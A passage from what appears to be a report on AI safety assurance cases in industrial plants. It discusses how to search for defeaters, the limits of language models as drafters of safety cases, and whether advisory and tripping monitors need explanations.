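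*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search for defeaters suffers from confirmation bias and differences in reviewers' expertise, and can become superficial. Planted flaws, suggested earlier as a test for regulators' assessors, would also test how well a plant's own challengers find defeaters.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, writing for the AI Now Institute, argue that writing a safety case is itself safety work. Khlaaf is a safety engineer who has worked on safety audits for nuclear plants, according to Oeko-Institut's *Beyond artificial safety*. An engineer who has to write "the data cover every season" will check, and may find that one pump was out of service for two summers. Suppliers now sell language models to draft regulatory documents, and a model can produce the same sentence without anyone checking. A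 reviewer who receives a fluent document has less reason to suspect a gap.

Drafting tools could handle the formatting and cross-references in a safety case, giving engineers more time to challenge its content. There is much less reason to use them for the claims and arguments, because engineers do their thinking while writing those. A language model would be safer as a challenger than as an author, since a bad claim may stay in the case for years, whereas engineers can dismiss a bad objection after an hour's work.

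### Whether safety functions need explanations

Specialists disagree about whether the sub-claim on explanations belongs in a case for a safety function. Some hold that nobody should rely on a system whose reasons they can't examine. The definition of AI assurance in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) requires outcomes to be "explainable to a layman". RegLab's participants also considered explainable AI essential, but not enough on its own where the stakes are high. Bye asks whether people can oversee a system without insight into it, and he would not allow AI into safety systems or the control loop without human oversight.

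The best evidence for this view comes from Salem, where the explanations led researchers and analysts to question the models' use of the bearing temperature. Limits on the models' output would not have prompted them to do so.

The opposing view is that a safety function needs bounded behaviour and independent protection. Winther and Fredriksen point out that this kind of architecture treats the AI as a black box, so its internal workings don't matter and it could even keep learning in service. They add that insisting on a safe AI can force a plant to use a less capable one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, similarly object to the drift in assurance from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". Plant operators trust a conventional temperature switch without an explanation of its output because its behaviour is simple and well tested.

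This position holds only where a barrier can measure the danger and there is a safe state to fall back on. Stopping a pump, for example, is safe only while enough others are running. Winther and Fredriksen also leave the interaction between people and AI out of their analysis. When a monitor advises staff, no interlock prevents a persuasive chart from leading them to a bad decision.

The second view is stronger for the monitor that trips the pump. The trip is over before anyone can read an explanation, and the switch and interlock limit the damage whether or not the explanation is faithful. Staff act partly on the advisory monitor's explanations, so a false one can directly cause harm. The safety case for the advisory monitor may therefore need better evidence about explanations than the case for the tripping monitor, even though the advisory monitor is less dangerous.

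A plant could avoid the problem by removing the chart from the display. The advisory case would then have four sub-claims instead of five, and at 95% each the guaranteed confidence would rise from 75% to 80%. That increase partly overstates the benefit, because the analysts would also lose their chance to notice that the model had learned the wrong thing. Engineers could still use the explanations during development, when a misleading one would only lead to an investigation and a good one may expose a flaw before the monitor reaches the plant.
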